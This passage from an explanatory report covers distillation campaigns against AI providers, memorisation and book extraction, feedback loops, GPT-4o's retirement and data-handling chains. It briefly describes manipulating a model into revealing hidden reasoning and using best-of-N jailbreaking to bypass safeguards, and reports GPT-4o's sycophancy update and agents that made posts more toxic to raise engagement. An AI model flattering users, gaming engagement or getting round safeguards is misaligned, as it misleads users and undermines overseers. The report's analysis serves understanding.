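| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | More than 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | More than 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
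| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic told US senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba from April 22 to June 5, according to Reuters. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. None of these counts measures how much a student model learned, but Anthropic says that in its own research, it improved a student model significantly with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

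OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a related campaign. The operators manipulated the model into repeating its reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users, in its visible answers. They did not break the reasoning's encryption or get into a database. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, puts the total at 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts.

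Some of the alleged copying also exposed customers' data. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers was an engineer whose requests contained working credentials for several large Chinese companies. If the account is accurate, Moonshot sent those credentials to Anthropic while trying to learn from Claude's answers.

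### The dispute over what counts as misuse

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations and DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry outside office hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier ministry statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and noted that the ministry denied the distillation while also defending it as widespread.

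A Moonshot employee gave a more specific answer in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The employee pointed out that the two models came out about two weeks apart, too short a time to train a frontier model (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that it used them in the last stages of training, which take much less time. The timing also doesn't rule out copying from older models.

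Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it matched details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but only Anthropic holds those records. Johnson (2026) observed in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign it reported. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) backed the companies in a joint advisory, but it wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. Large, coordinated collection probably did take place, since several companies describe the same pattern, but the claims about which model benefited, and by how much, need better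 evidence.

Even if everyone agreed on what happened, they would still disagree about what was wrong with it. Experts quoted by Shen argued that copyright does not protect a model's output. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why American companies lobbied instead of suing. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in itself, but objects to doing it covertly, at industrial scale and without permission.

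The training method is the same in every case, so the strongest complaint is about how the companies got access. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud however the answers are used. A company that pays under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers may be breaking its contract, but that is much harder to call theft.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would find in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a student on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. One version of GPT-4.1 chose the owl about 12 percent of the time before training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and about 60 percent afterwards.

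The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument explains why. Suppose both models start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and that giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights slightly, to $\theta_0+\delta$. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own shift is

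$$\delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and usually moves a little towards it, even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the same outputs can push it in an unrelated direction.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small open Qwen model, and that Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by freezing the original weights and adjusting a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results. The formula above does not assume LoRA, but it gives only the direction of the student's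 movement, not its size, which could be too small to notice under other kinds of training.

The need for a shared base model is reassuring for a provider worried about competitors, because a rival that distils the provider's answers into its own model probably won't inherit hidden traits this way. The risk is greater for a company that trains new versions of a model on an older version's output. Deleting every answer that mentions an unwanted trait may not keep the trait out of the next version.

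### Recall of training text

Models can also repeat passages from their training data. The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Because models pick words partly at random, researchers increasingly calculate the probability of the whole continuation,

$$P=\prod_{t=51}^{100}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

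If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it recites the passage about 60 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, but an attacker who asks 134 times still has an even chance of getting the passage at least once. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a passage is safe.

Some language models can reproduce long stretches of famous books. Earlier work recovered entire copyrighted books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial services by asking each model to continue a book's opening and then keep going. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent, with no attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent after the researchers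 used best-of-N jailbreaking to bypass its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 percent. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it. It may be copying the passage from the prompt, or the passage may be easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring, as a control, how probable the model finds similar text that was not in its training data, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher. In one of its comparisons, capable models reproduced training text and unseen text at essentially the same rate, so the exact matches were not evidence of memorisation.

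The results for books do not transfer directly to customers' conversations. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that recall rises with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. The internet contains many copies and quotations of Harry Potter, but the warehouse worker describes her dismissal only once. A model trained on her conversation is therefore much less likely to recite it, although early extraction attacks recovered some rare and sensitive passages.

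If a provider trained on 30,000 of the legal assistant's requests without removing duplicates, the training data would contain the deployer's standing instructions 30,000 times, making the model more likely to recite them. A dismissal letter that the worker pastes into several conversations would also appear a few times. Removing duplicates before training is therefore a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

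Filters that block exact matches protect less than they seem to, since a model's output can differ from the original by a comma and still reveal the same information. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) cites work on the later stages of training, where companies would typically use conversations. That work found leaks of meaning that comparisons of exact wording miss. In the worker's case, a paraphrase that kept her employer, her illness and the date would do as much harm as a quotation.

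Deleting the original conversation also leaves any traces of it in the model. Engineers usually can't identify where in a model's weights a particular text is stored, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, so they have no simple way to remove it after training. A user who withdraws permission can keep her conversations out of the next model, but the current one may still contain traces of them.

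### What the defences cost honest users

Restricting access to scores works fairly well against the attack that reveals a model's width. Refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive, and developers can still use either feature alone. Removing the bias feature entirely would hurt people who use it to keep answers within a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would block the attack and still let them do some of this.

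Outside researchers lose more when a service returns only text, because the control test for memorisation needs the probability of each token. They can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, but a continuation with a 0.5 percent chance appears only about five times in 1,000 answers. Coarser outputs therefore make it harder to check whether a provider's model reproduces private text. A provider could avoid much of this loss by giving vetted researchers the full token probabilities.

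Per-account limits do little against distillation. Moonshot's alleged relay used 5,380 accounts, each averaging under six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at roughly 860 exchanges per account per day, which a busy coding agent could also reach. To catch such campaigns, a provider has to compare accounts with each other, which requires logs. Anthropic also makes some suspicious users verify their identity, so honest users flagged by mistake lose their anonymity.

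The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the distillers learn less from them. This risks giving honest customers altered answers too. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, so about two thirds of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest customers. If the legal assistant's account were among them, the worker could get worse advice, and neither she nor the deployer would know why. Blocking a suspicious account is fairer, because its owner can see the block and appeal.

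Hiding the model's reasoning withholds some of the most useful training material without changing the final answer. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and it stops new developer accounts from editing the messages that precede that reasoning in a conversation. The editing rule also restricts developers who trim or correct earlier messages for ordinary reasons. An engineer trying to find out why the assistant gave the wrong deadline sees only a summary, which may leave out the step where the model went wrong. Researchers who study whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour have the same problem and depend on the provider for the full text.

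## How users adapt to a service and how their reactions return to it

People learn a lot about an AI service by using it. After a few weeks, the warehouse worker may notice that the legal assistant does better when she pastes in her contract, or that it gets deadlines wrong when she forgets to name her country. The service's description mentions neither fact, and she found them through ordinary use rather than an attack. The provider can also learn from her by recording how she reacts to the answers, and it can use those reactions to change the model.

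### What users come to rely on

Software engineers have a rule about this called Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google. Once a service has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour that users can observe, whatever the contract promises. Suppose the legal assistant happens to begin each answer about dismissal with "Yes" or "No", and a trade union volunteer writes a script that sorts cases by that first word. A new model that begins with "It depends" may give better advice, but it breaks the script. Even if each user has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of relying on a particular quirk, the chance that at least one of 50,000 users does is

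$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000}\approx 0.993.$$

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, described the same problem at Google in 2015. It calls a system like the volunteer's script an *undeclared consumer*, because it uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing. The owner then can't predict what a change will break. Ordinary software has this problem too, but it is harder to draw a firm boundary around a model, because engineers turn to machine learning when they can't write down the behaviour they want. The paper uses the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to sum up how heavily the parts of a model also depend on each other.

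Fixing the errors in one system's output can make another system worse if it has adjusted to them, as Sculley and colleagues point out. The same can happen to a person. If the assistant always gives time limits a week too short, the worker may learn to add a week. When the provider corrects the model, she still adds the week and files her claim a week late.

Users still mostly benefit from learning a tool's limits. A user who has seen the assistant confuse two countries' laws will check which country's law it is applying, and that habit probably protects her better than a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. But she learned it from one version of the model, which the supplier may replace without telling her or the deployer. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of anything that others depend on until somebody has checked the new version. However, the copy becomes outdated,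 and the company has to maintain two versions.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI found out how much its users relied on GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT with no transition period, according to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use these models through OpenAI's API.

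The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users had it again. According to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*, he admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work.

GPT-5 was better at reasoning and programming, so most complaints were about other things. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days of that month. About 13 percent described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27 percent described emotional attachment, and 6 percent described both. Some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building prompts and routines around them, and they lost that work when the model disappeared. Naito (2025), in *The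 GPT-4o Shock*, found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of 74 Japanese posts from the first 48 hours, but only 38 percent of 76 English ones.

These studies show why people objected better than they show how many did. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. When OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, it reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI 2026). Free users couldn't choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Even 0.1 percent of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 would be 700,000 people.

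Users lost some of what they relied on before GPT-4o was finally retired. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces these changes alongside an analysis of 61,846 posts. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI also offered developers the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through its API, under a name that always pointed to the latest update, and removed that name on February 17, 2026. It never released a fixed copy of this later version. The newest fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so developers who had tuned a product to the model's behaviour in 2025 had no way to keep that behaviour.

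The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest copy available to developers. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models, but not the training data or methods, so that people could run them without OpenAI's help. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) describes similar complaints from users in November about that model's planned retirement.

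OpenAI says the protests also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users who settled on GPT-5.1 as a replacement soon lost it, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### How people learn a hidden threshold

Users adapt more deliberately when a service makes decisions about them. Suppose the deployer of the legal assistant gets funding for free calls with a lawyer. Its software reads each user's account of the dispute, shows her a score from 0 to 100 for the strength of her case, and offers a call if the score reaches a secret threshold. The deployer wants to help people whose honest account would score at least 60. If all users were honest, their scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

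Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which the decision-maker chooses a rule $f$ first and the applicant responds. The rule gives $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. An applicant whose true position is $x$ can present herself as $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$, and she picks

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\,[f(y)-c(x,y)].$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, so she changes her application if the effort and risk of doing so total less than 2. If each point of exaggeration adds 0.1 in effort and risk, the assistant's users will exaggerate by up to almost 20 points to get a call, but only if they know what score they need.

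The share of wrong decisions depends on both the threshold and how many users know it:

| Users who know the threshold | Threshold at 60 | Threshold at 70 | Threshold at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Half | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everybody | 20% | 10% | 0% |

If nobody knows the threshold, everyone is honest and a threshold of 60 classifies every user correctly. If everybody knows it, the deployer can get the same result by setting it at 80, because users with honest scores above 60 will exaggerate enough to reach it, while for those below 60 the effort isn't worth it. If half the users know, no threshold brings the error rate below 10 percent. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use the term *price of opacity* in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* for the extra error caused by hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming. Here, hiding the threshold of 80 from half the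 users raises the error rate from 0 to 10 percent, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points.

Publishing the threshold harms some users in a way that these error rates don't measure. With the threshold at 80, users with honest scores between 60 and 80 have to exaggerate to get the help the deployer wanted to give them, and on average they lose half of the call's value by doing so. Users in this range who refuse to exaggerate get no help.

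A secret threshold is unlikely to stay secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. If 99 users who didn't know the threshold post their scores on a forum, along with whether they got a call, the highest refused score and the lowest accepted one will be only about 2 points apart on average. A single user who can rewrite her account and resubmit it could find the threshold among 100 possible values in seven tries by halving the range each time. Users can expose the deployer's private rule in these ways without breaking into anything, using only results that each may be entitled to know.

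Users won't all learn the threshold at the same time. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) points out that loan applicants infer a bank's hidden rule from their friends' experiences, so people in different social circles form different ideas of it. A warehouse worker in an active union chat might hear about the threshold within days, while a cleaner who works alone might never hear of it. In the table's middle row with a threshold of 80, all the wrong decisions are refusals of deserving users who didn't know the threshold.

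If the deployer kept changing the threshold, people would still guess the current one from the old ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people remember old rules for longer. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is ten.

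With a single score and a known cost of exaggeration, it is easy to work out that the best response is to raise the threshold by 20 points. Finding the best rule gets much harder when people can change many things about an application at different costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it is computationally intractable in general, though they found efficient methods for some natural kinds of cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding rules that are merely better than their close neighbours. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easier in practice. When Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even with a rough guess at the spammers' costs and only a little gaming.

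Some adaptation improves the decision. If the worker raises her score by adding the date of her sick note, the lawyer gets a better account of the case. A deployer can encourage this by rewarding facts that are useful and hard to fake, and by telling users which facts it needs.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The deployer will eventually retrain its scoring software on the accounts that users submit, and by then users will have written those accounts with the old threshold in mind. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of this situation. A prediction is *performative* if making it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

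Write $\theta$ for a model's settings and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys a model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whatever $\theta$ is. Retraining picks the settings with the smallest average error $\ell$ on the data that the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

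A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. The error measure contributes $\gamma$, which describes how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$, which limits how fast its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

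$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

and that each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Above that limit, it can fail to converge.

In a one-variable example, the assistant shows users a predicted wait of $\theta$ minutes for the lawyer's call, and each week the deployer resets the prediction to the previous week's average wait. When the predicted wait is long, fewer people join the queue and the real wait gets shorter. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. In one case, the real wait is $30-0.5\theta$ minutes, so each extra predicted minute shortens it by half a minute. In another, users react three times as strongly and the real wait is $50-1.5\theta$ minutes. A prediction of 20 minutes is correct in both cases.

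| Week | Prediction when $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Prediction when $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 19.75 | 13.25 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 30.1 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 4.8 |

The deployer follows the same sensible procedure in both columns, but in the second its errors grow by half each week. Since a wait can't fall below zero, the predictions would end up jumping between 0 and 50 minutes. The deployer can fix this by moving the prediction only 40 percent of the way towards last week's average, which takes it from 22 straight to 20. Smaller updates would slow the growth of the errors but not stop it if the predictions reinforced themselves, for example if each extra predicted minute added a minute and a half to the real wait.

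Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains its credit-scoring model while applicants adjust their records. Retraining settled within a few rounds when records were hard for applicants to change and diverged when they were easy to change.

A stable model can look right without being the best one available. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model brings about never contradict it. They distinguish *learning*, predicting people better as they are, from *steering*, pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

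An example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to the legal assistant, shows why steering is a worry. Suppose workers with written evidence win 70 percent of their cases and workers without it win 30 percent. The assistant tells each worker her chances, which affects how hard she prepares. Every ten points above 50 in the forecast add two points to her real chance, and every ten below take two away. The stable forecasts are 75 and 25 percent, and both come exactly true. But the forecasts with the lowest average squared error are about 83 and 17 percent, although the real rates are then 77 and 23. These forecasts are too extreme, but they score better because they make the outcomes more one-sided. A company that tuned the assistant purely for accuracy after release would therefore get a better score by discouraging workers without written evidence.

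The theorem doesn't apply directly to large language models, whose training error has many separate low points instead of one. It also assumes that people respond the same way every time a given model appears, while real users remember earlier versions. It still helps identify dangerous loops by comparing how strongly people react with how firmly the training objective holds the model in place.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

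Companies that run chatbots also deliberately train them on users' reactions. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o released on April 24 and 25, 2025, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*.

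OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including some meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

It is easy to see how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ in the total, the scores are

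$$\text{honest}=0.9-0.3w,\qquad \text{flattering}=0.7+0.2w.$$

Training favours the honest answer as long as $w$, the weight on what users like, is below 0.4. Two changes that each raise $w$ by 0.25 would pass if tested separately, but together they bring $w$ to 0.5, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations before release covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were positive.

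The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, so a model that had learned to earn approval would naturally do well. A rating also records how the worker feels when she reads that her case is strong, months before a tribunal decides it. In its first statement on the problem, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

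OpenAI watched early use for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also acknowledged that some faults appear only in real use. Users' reactions helped cause the problem but also helped expose it, so a provider that ignored them altogether would have been slower to notice.

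A similar loop can form within a single task, without retraining. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan and colleagues studied models that see the effects of their earlier output and then try again. An agent told to increase engagement on social media, for example, can compare its past posts and make the next one more provocative. In their experiments, engagement and toxicity both rose over successive rounds, although nobody had asked for toxic posts. The models they used are now old, but an evaluation that checks one answer to one prompt still can't detect a problem that takes several rounds to develop.

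Feedback loops can also form between separate systems. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose prediction models affect each other through the stock market. If the worker writes to her employer with the legal assistant's help and the employer drafts its replies with another AI service, each model responds to the other's output. Neither provider can see the whole exchange, and neither would find the loop by testing its own model.

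### Model habits in human language

Some reactions to AI services appear outside them, in how people write and speak. Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve", and the cause seems to be training on human ratings of answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that found no explanation in the models' design or training data, and a later experiment on a Llama model that linked the overuse more directly to the ratings. If so, the raters' preferences have spread into the vocabulary of millions of other people.

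It is hard to tell from written text whether people have changed, because a model may have written it. The same overview cites estimates that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and that models had modified about 22 percent of the content of computer science papers by September 2024. Even light use can change the wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how much editing changed the word frequencies in a writer's first draft of an essay, on a scale where 0 means no change. People who revised their own drafts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while models averaged 0.476.

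Vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new topics and new authors. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a raw count mixes changes in writing with changes in who is writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found significant shifts in 13 percent of the words it tracked in scientific papers. To separate style from topic, it had language models paraphrase older papers, keeping the subject but changing the wording. The words the models added or removed overlapped with the words that had risen or fallen in actual papers, and almost all of the overlap was in general vocabulary rather than technical terms. This is good evidence that AI use has changed the style of papers, but it can't distinguish authors who pasted in a model's sentences from authors who have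 learned to write like one.

Spontaneous speech is better evidence, since people rarely read a conversation from a screen. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) examined conversational podcasts about science and technology. The study used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of comparison series, to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used the word about 44 percent more than this estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. The same method very rarely produced gaps that large in cases where ChatGPT should have had no effect ($p=0.01$). Across the vocabulary, words that ChatGPT favours more strongly also tended to rise more in speech.

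*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson et al., 2025) also studied unscripted podcasts, tracking 34 words that had become much more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. According to the overview on multimodal models, an analysis of 22 million words of such speech found the same shift towards models' vocabulary.

The evidence that chatbots have some causal influence on speech is therefore fairly strong, but only for a narrow group. Both studies deliberately looked at science and technology, where speakers are more likely than average to use chatbots or read their output. A synthetic control also can't rule out another event in the same period that affected "delve" but not the comparison series. And a podcaster who says "delve" may have picked it up from a colleague or an article instead of a chatbot, which would still be influence, but indirect.

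*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) has the widest coverage. It had GPT-4.1 continue human texts in each language and listed the words that the model used more than the human authors did. Those words became more common in news writing, while a matched set of ordinary words didn't, so a general drift in vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. But some newsrooms use AI to write or edit, so the change in news text doesn't establish that journalists themselves write differently.

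The overall effect on science looks modest. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts just over a thousand affected words, with the strongest changes in computer science and almost none in mathematics. It understates the change by calling this number negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in its data. Most distinct words in a large collection are rare names, formulas and misspellings, while an affected word may appear in half of all papers. The share of running text that has changed would be a fairer measure.

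Many of the shifts have also reversed. In scientific papers, "delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. In podcasts, it has dropped back towards its expected level. Newer models may use it less, but people also learned to avoid it once it became known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common in speech. Published lists of AI words are therefore performative as well, because writers who know what is on a list stop using those words, which makes the list worse at detecting AI text.

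## The companies that handle a request

Using the legal assistant shows the warehouse worker how it behaves, but not which companies read her question. The chain often extends beyond the deployer, its monitoring company, the router and the provider. Each of these companies rents machines and buys software from others, and a provider may pass the request to another company that runs the model.

### What each company can see

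| Company | What it can see | What binds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Data on its disks, unless the customer holds the only keys, and in principle the memory of running machines | Its contract with whoever rents the machines |
| Router | The whole prompt and answer, and the deployer's account | Its agreement with the deployer |
| Provider | The whole prompt and answer, often under the router's account instead of the deployer's | Its agreement with the router, or with a deployer that buys directly |
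| Reseller behind the provider | The whole prompt and answer | Its terms with whoever forwarded the request |
| Analytics or support vendor | Names, email addresses, page visits and support tickets, but no prompts unless somebody sends them | Its contract with the company that uses it |
| Author of an open-source package | Normally nothing, but the package's code can read whatever the program running it can read | Usually a licence that disclaims liability |

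Encryption protects the prompt between companies, but the router, the provider and the reseller each decrypt it on arrival and handle it as readable text. The worker has a contract only with the deployer, and the deployer may never have heard of the reseller.

Companies pass their obligations down the chain through data-processing agreements. Under European data protection law, the deployer is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*, and any company the processor hires for this work is a *subprocessor*.

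### OpenRouter's agreement with its customers

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) makes it a contractual obligation for the company not to store prompts and answers by default, with exceptions for legal requirements and for dealing with misuse. The obligation covers only the content of requests, so OpenRouter can still keep billing records, security logs and abuse-monitoring metadata. It can store these outside the European Union even for customers who choose EU-only processing.

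Under this agreement, customers must not send OpenRouter "sensitive data" unless it has agreed otherwise, and the definition includes employment information, health information and trade union membership. The worker is asking the legal assistant about a dismissal during sick leave, so a deployer that sent her question under the standard terms would probably be breaking the agreement itself.

OpenRouter must sign a contract with each subprocessor, and the contract must protect data about as well as OpenRouter's own agreement does. The list of subprocessors is on a separate web page, but the agreement's security schedule names three suppliers: Google Cloud hosts the service, Cloudflare filters hostile traffic and Datadog collects logs. A filter like Cloudflare's typically has to decrypt requests to inspect them. What Datadog can see depends on what OpenRouter's engineers write to the logs.

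OpenRouter gives customers who subscribe to notifications 30 days' warning of a new subprocessor, and they can object. If OpenRouter can't find an alternative within 60 days, customers can cancel the affected part of the service and get back what they prepaid for it. But the warning doesn't cover model providers, which read every prompt. Customers can block particular providers in their settings, but they need to know which ones to block.

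A customer can also restrict its requests to providers on OpenRouter's list for zero data retention. The list is based on what each provider has published or told OpenRouter about its policy, and OpenRouter expressly does not guarantee that providers comply. Another clause makes OpenRouter liable for its subprocessors' actions as if they were its own, within the limits in its main terms. If a provider leaked the worker's question, the deployer would rely on the liability clause, and OpenRouter would presumably reply that it had not guaranteed the provider's compliance.

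OpenRouter also promises to report an incident at its own company or a subprocessor within 72 hours of learning of it. A customer can pay for one independent audit a year. Neither right is much use if none of the companies handling the request has noticed a theft.

### Two million planted secrets

From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and waited to see who used the secrets in them (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Moore created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing whether attackers can break into a system, and is chief research officer at Dragos, the security company whose canaries were among the prompts stolen from Together AI.

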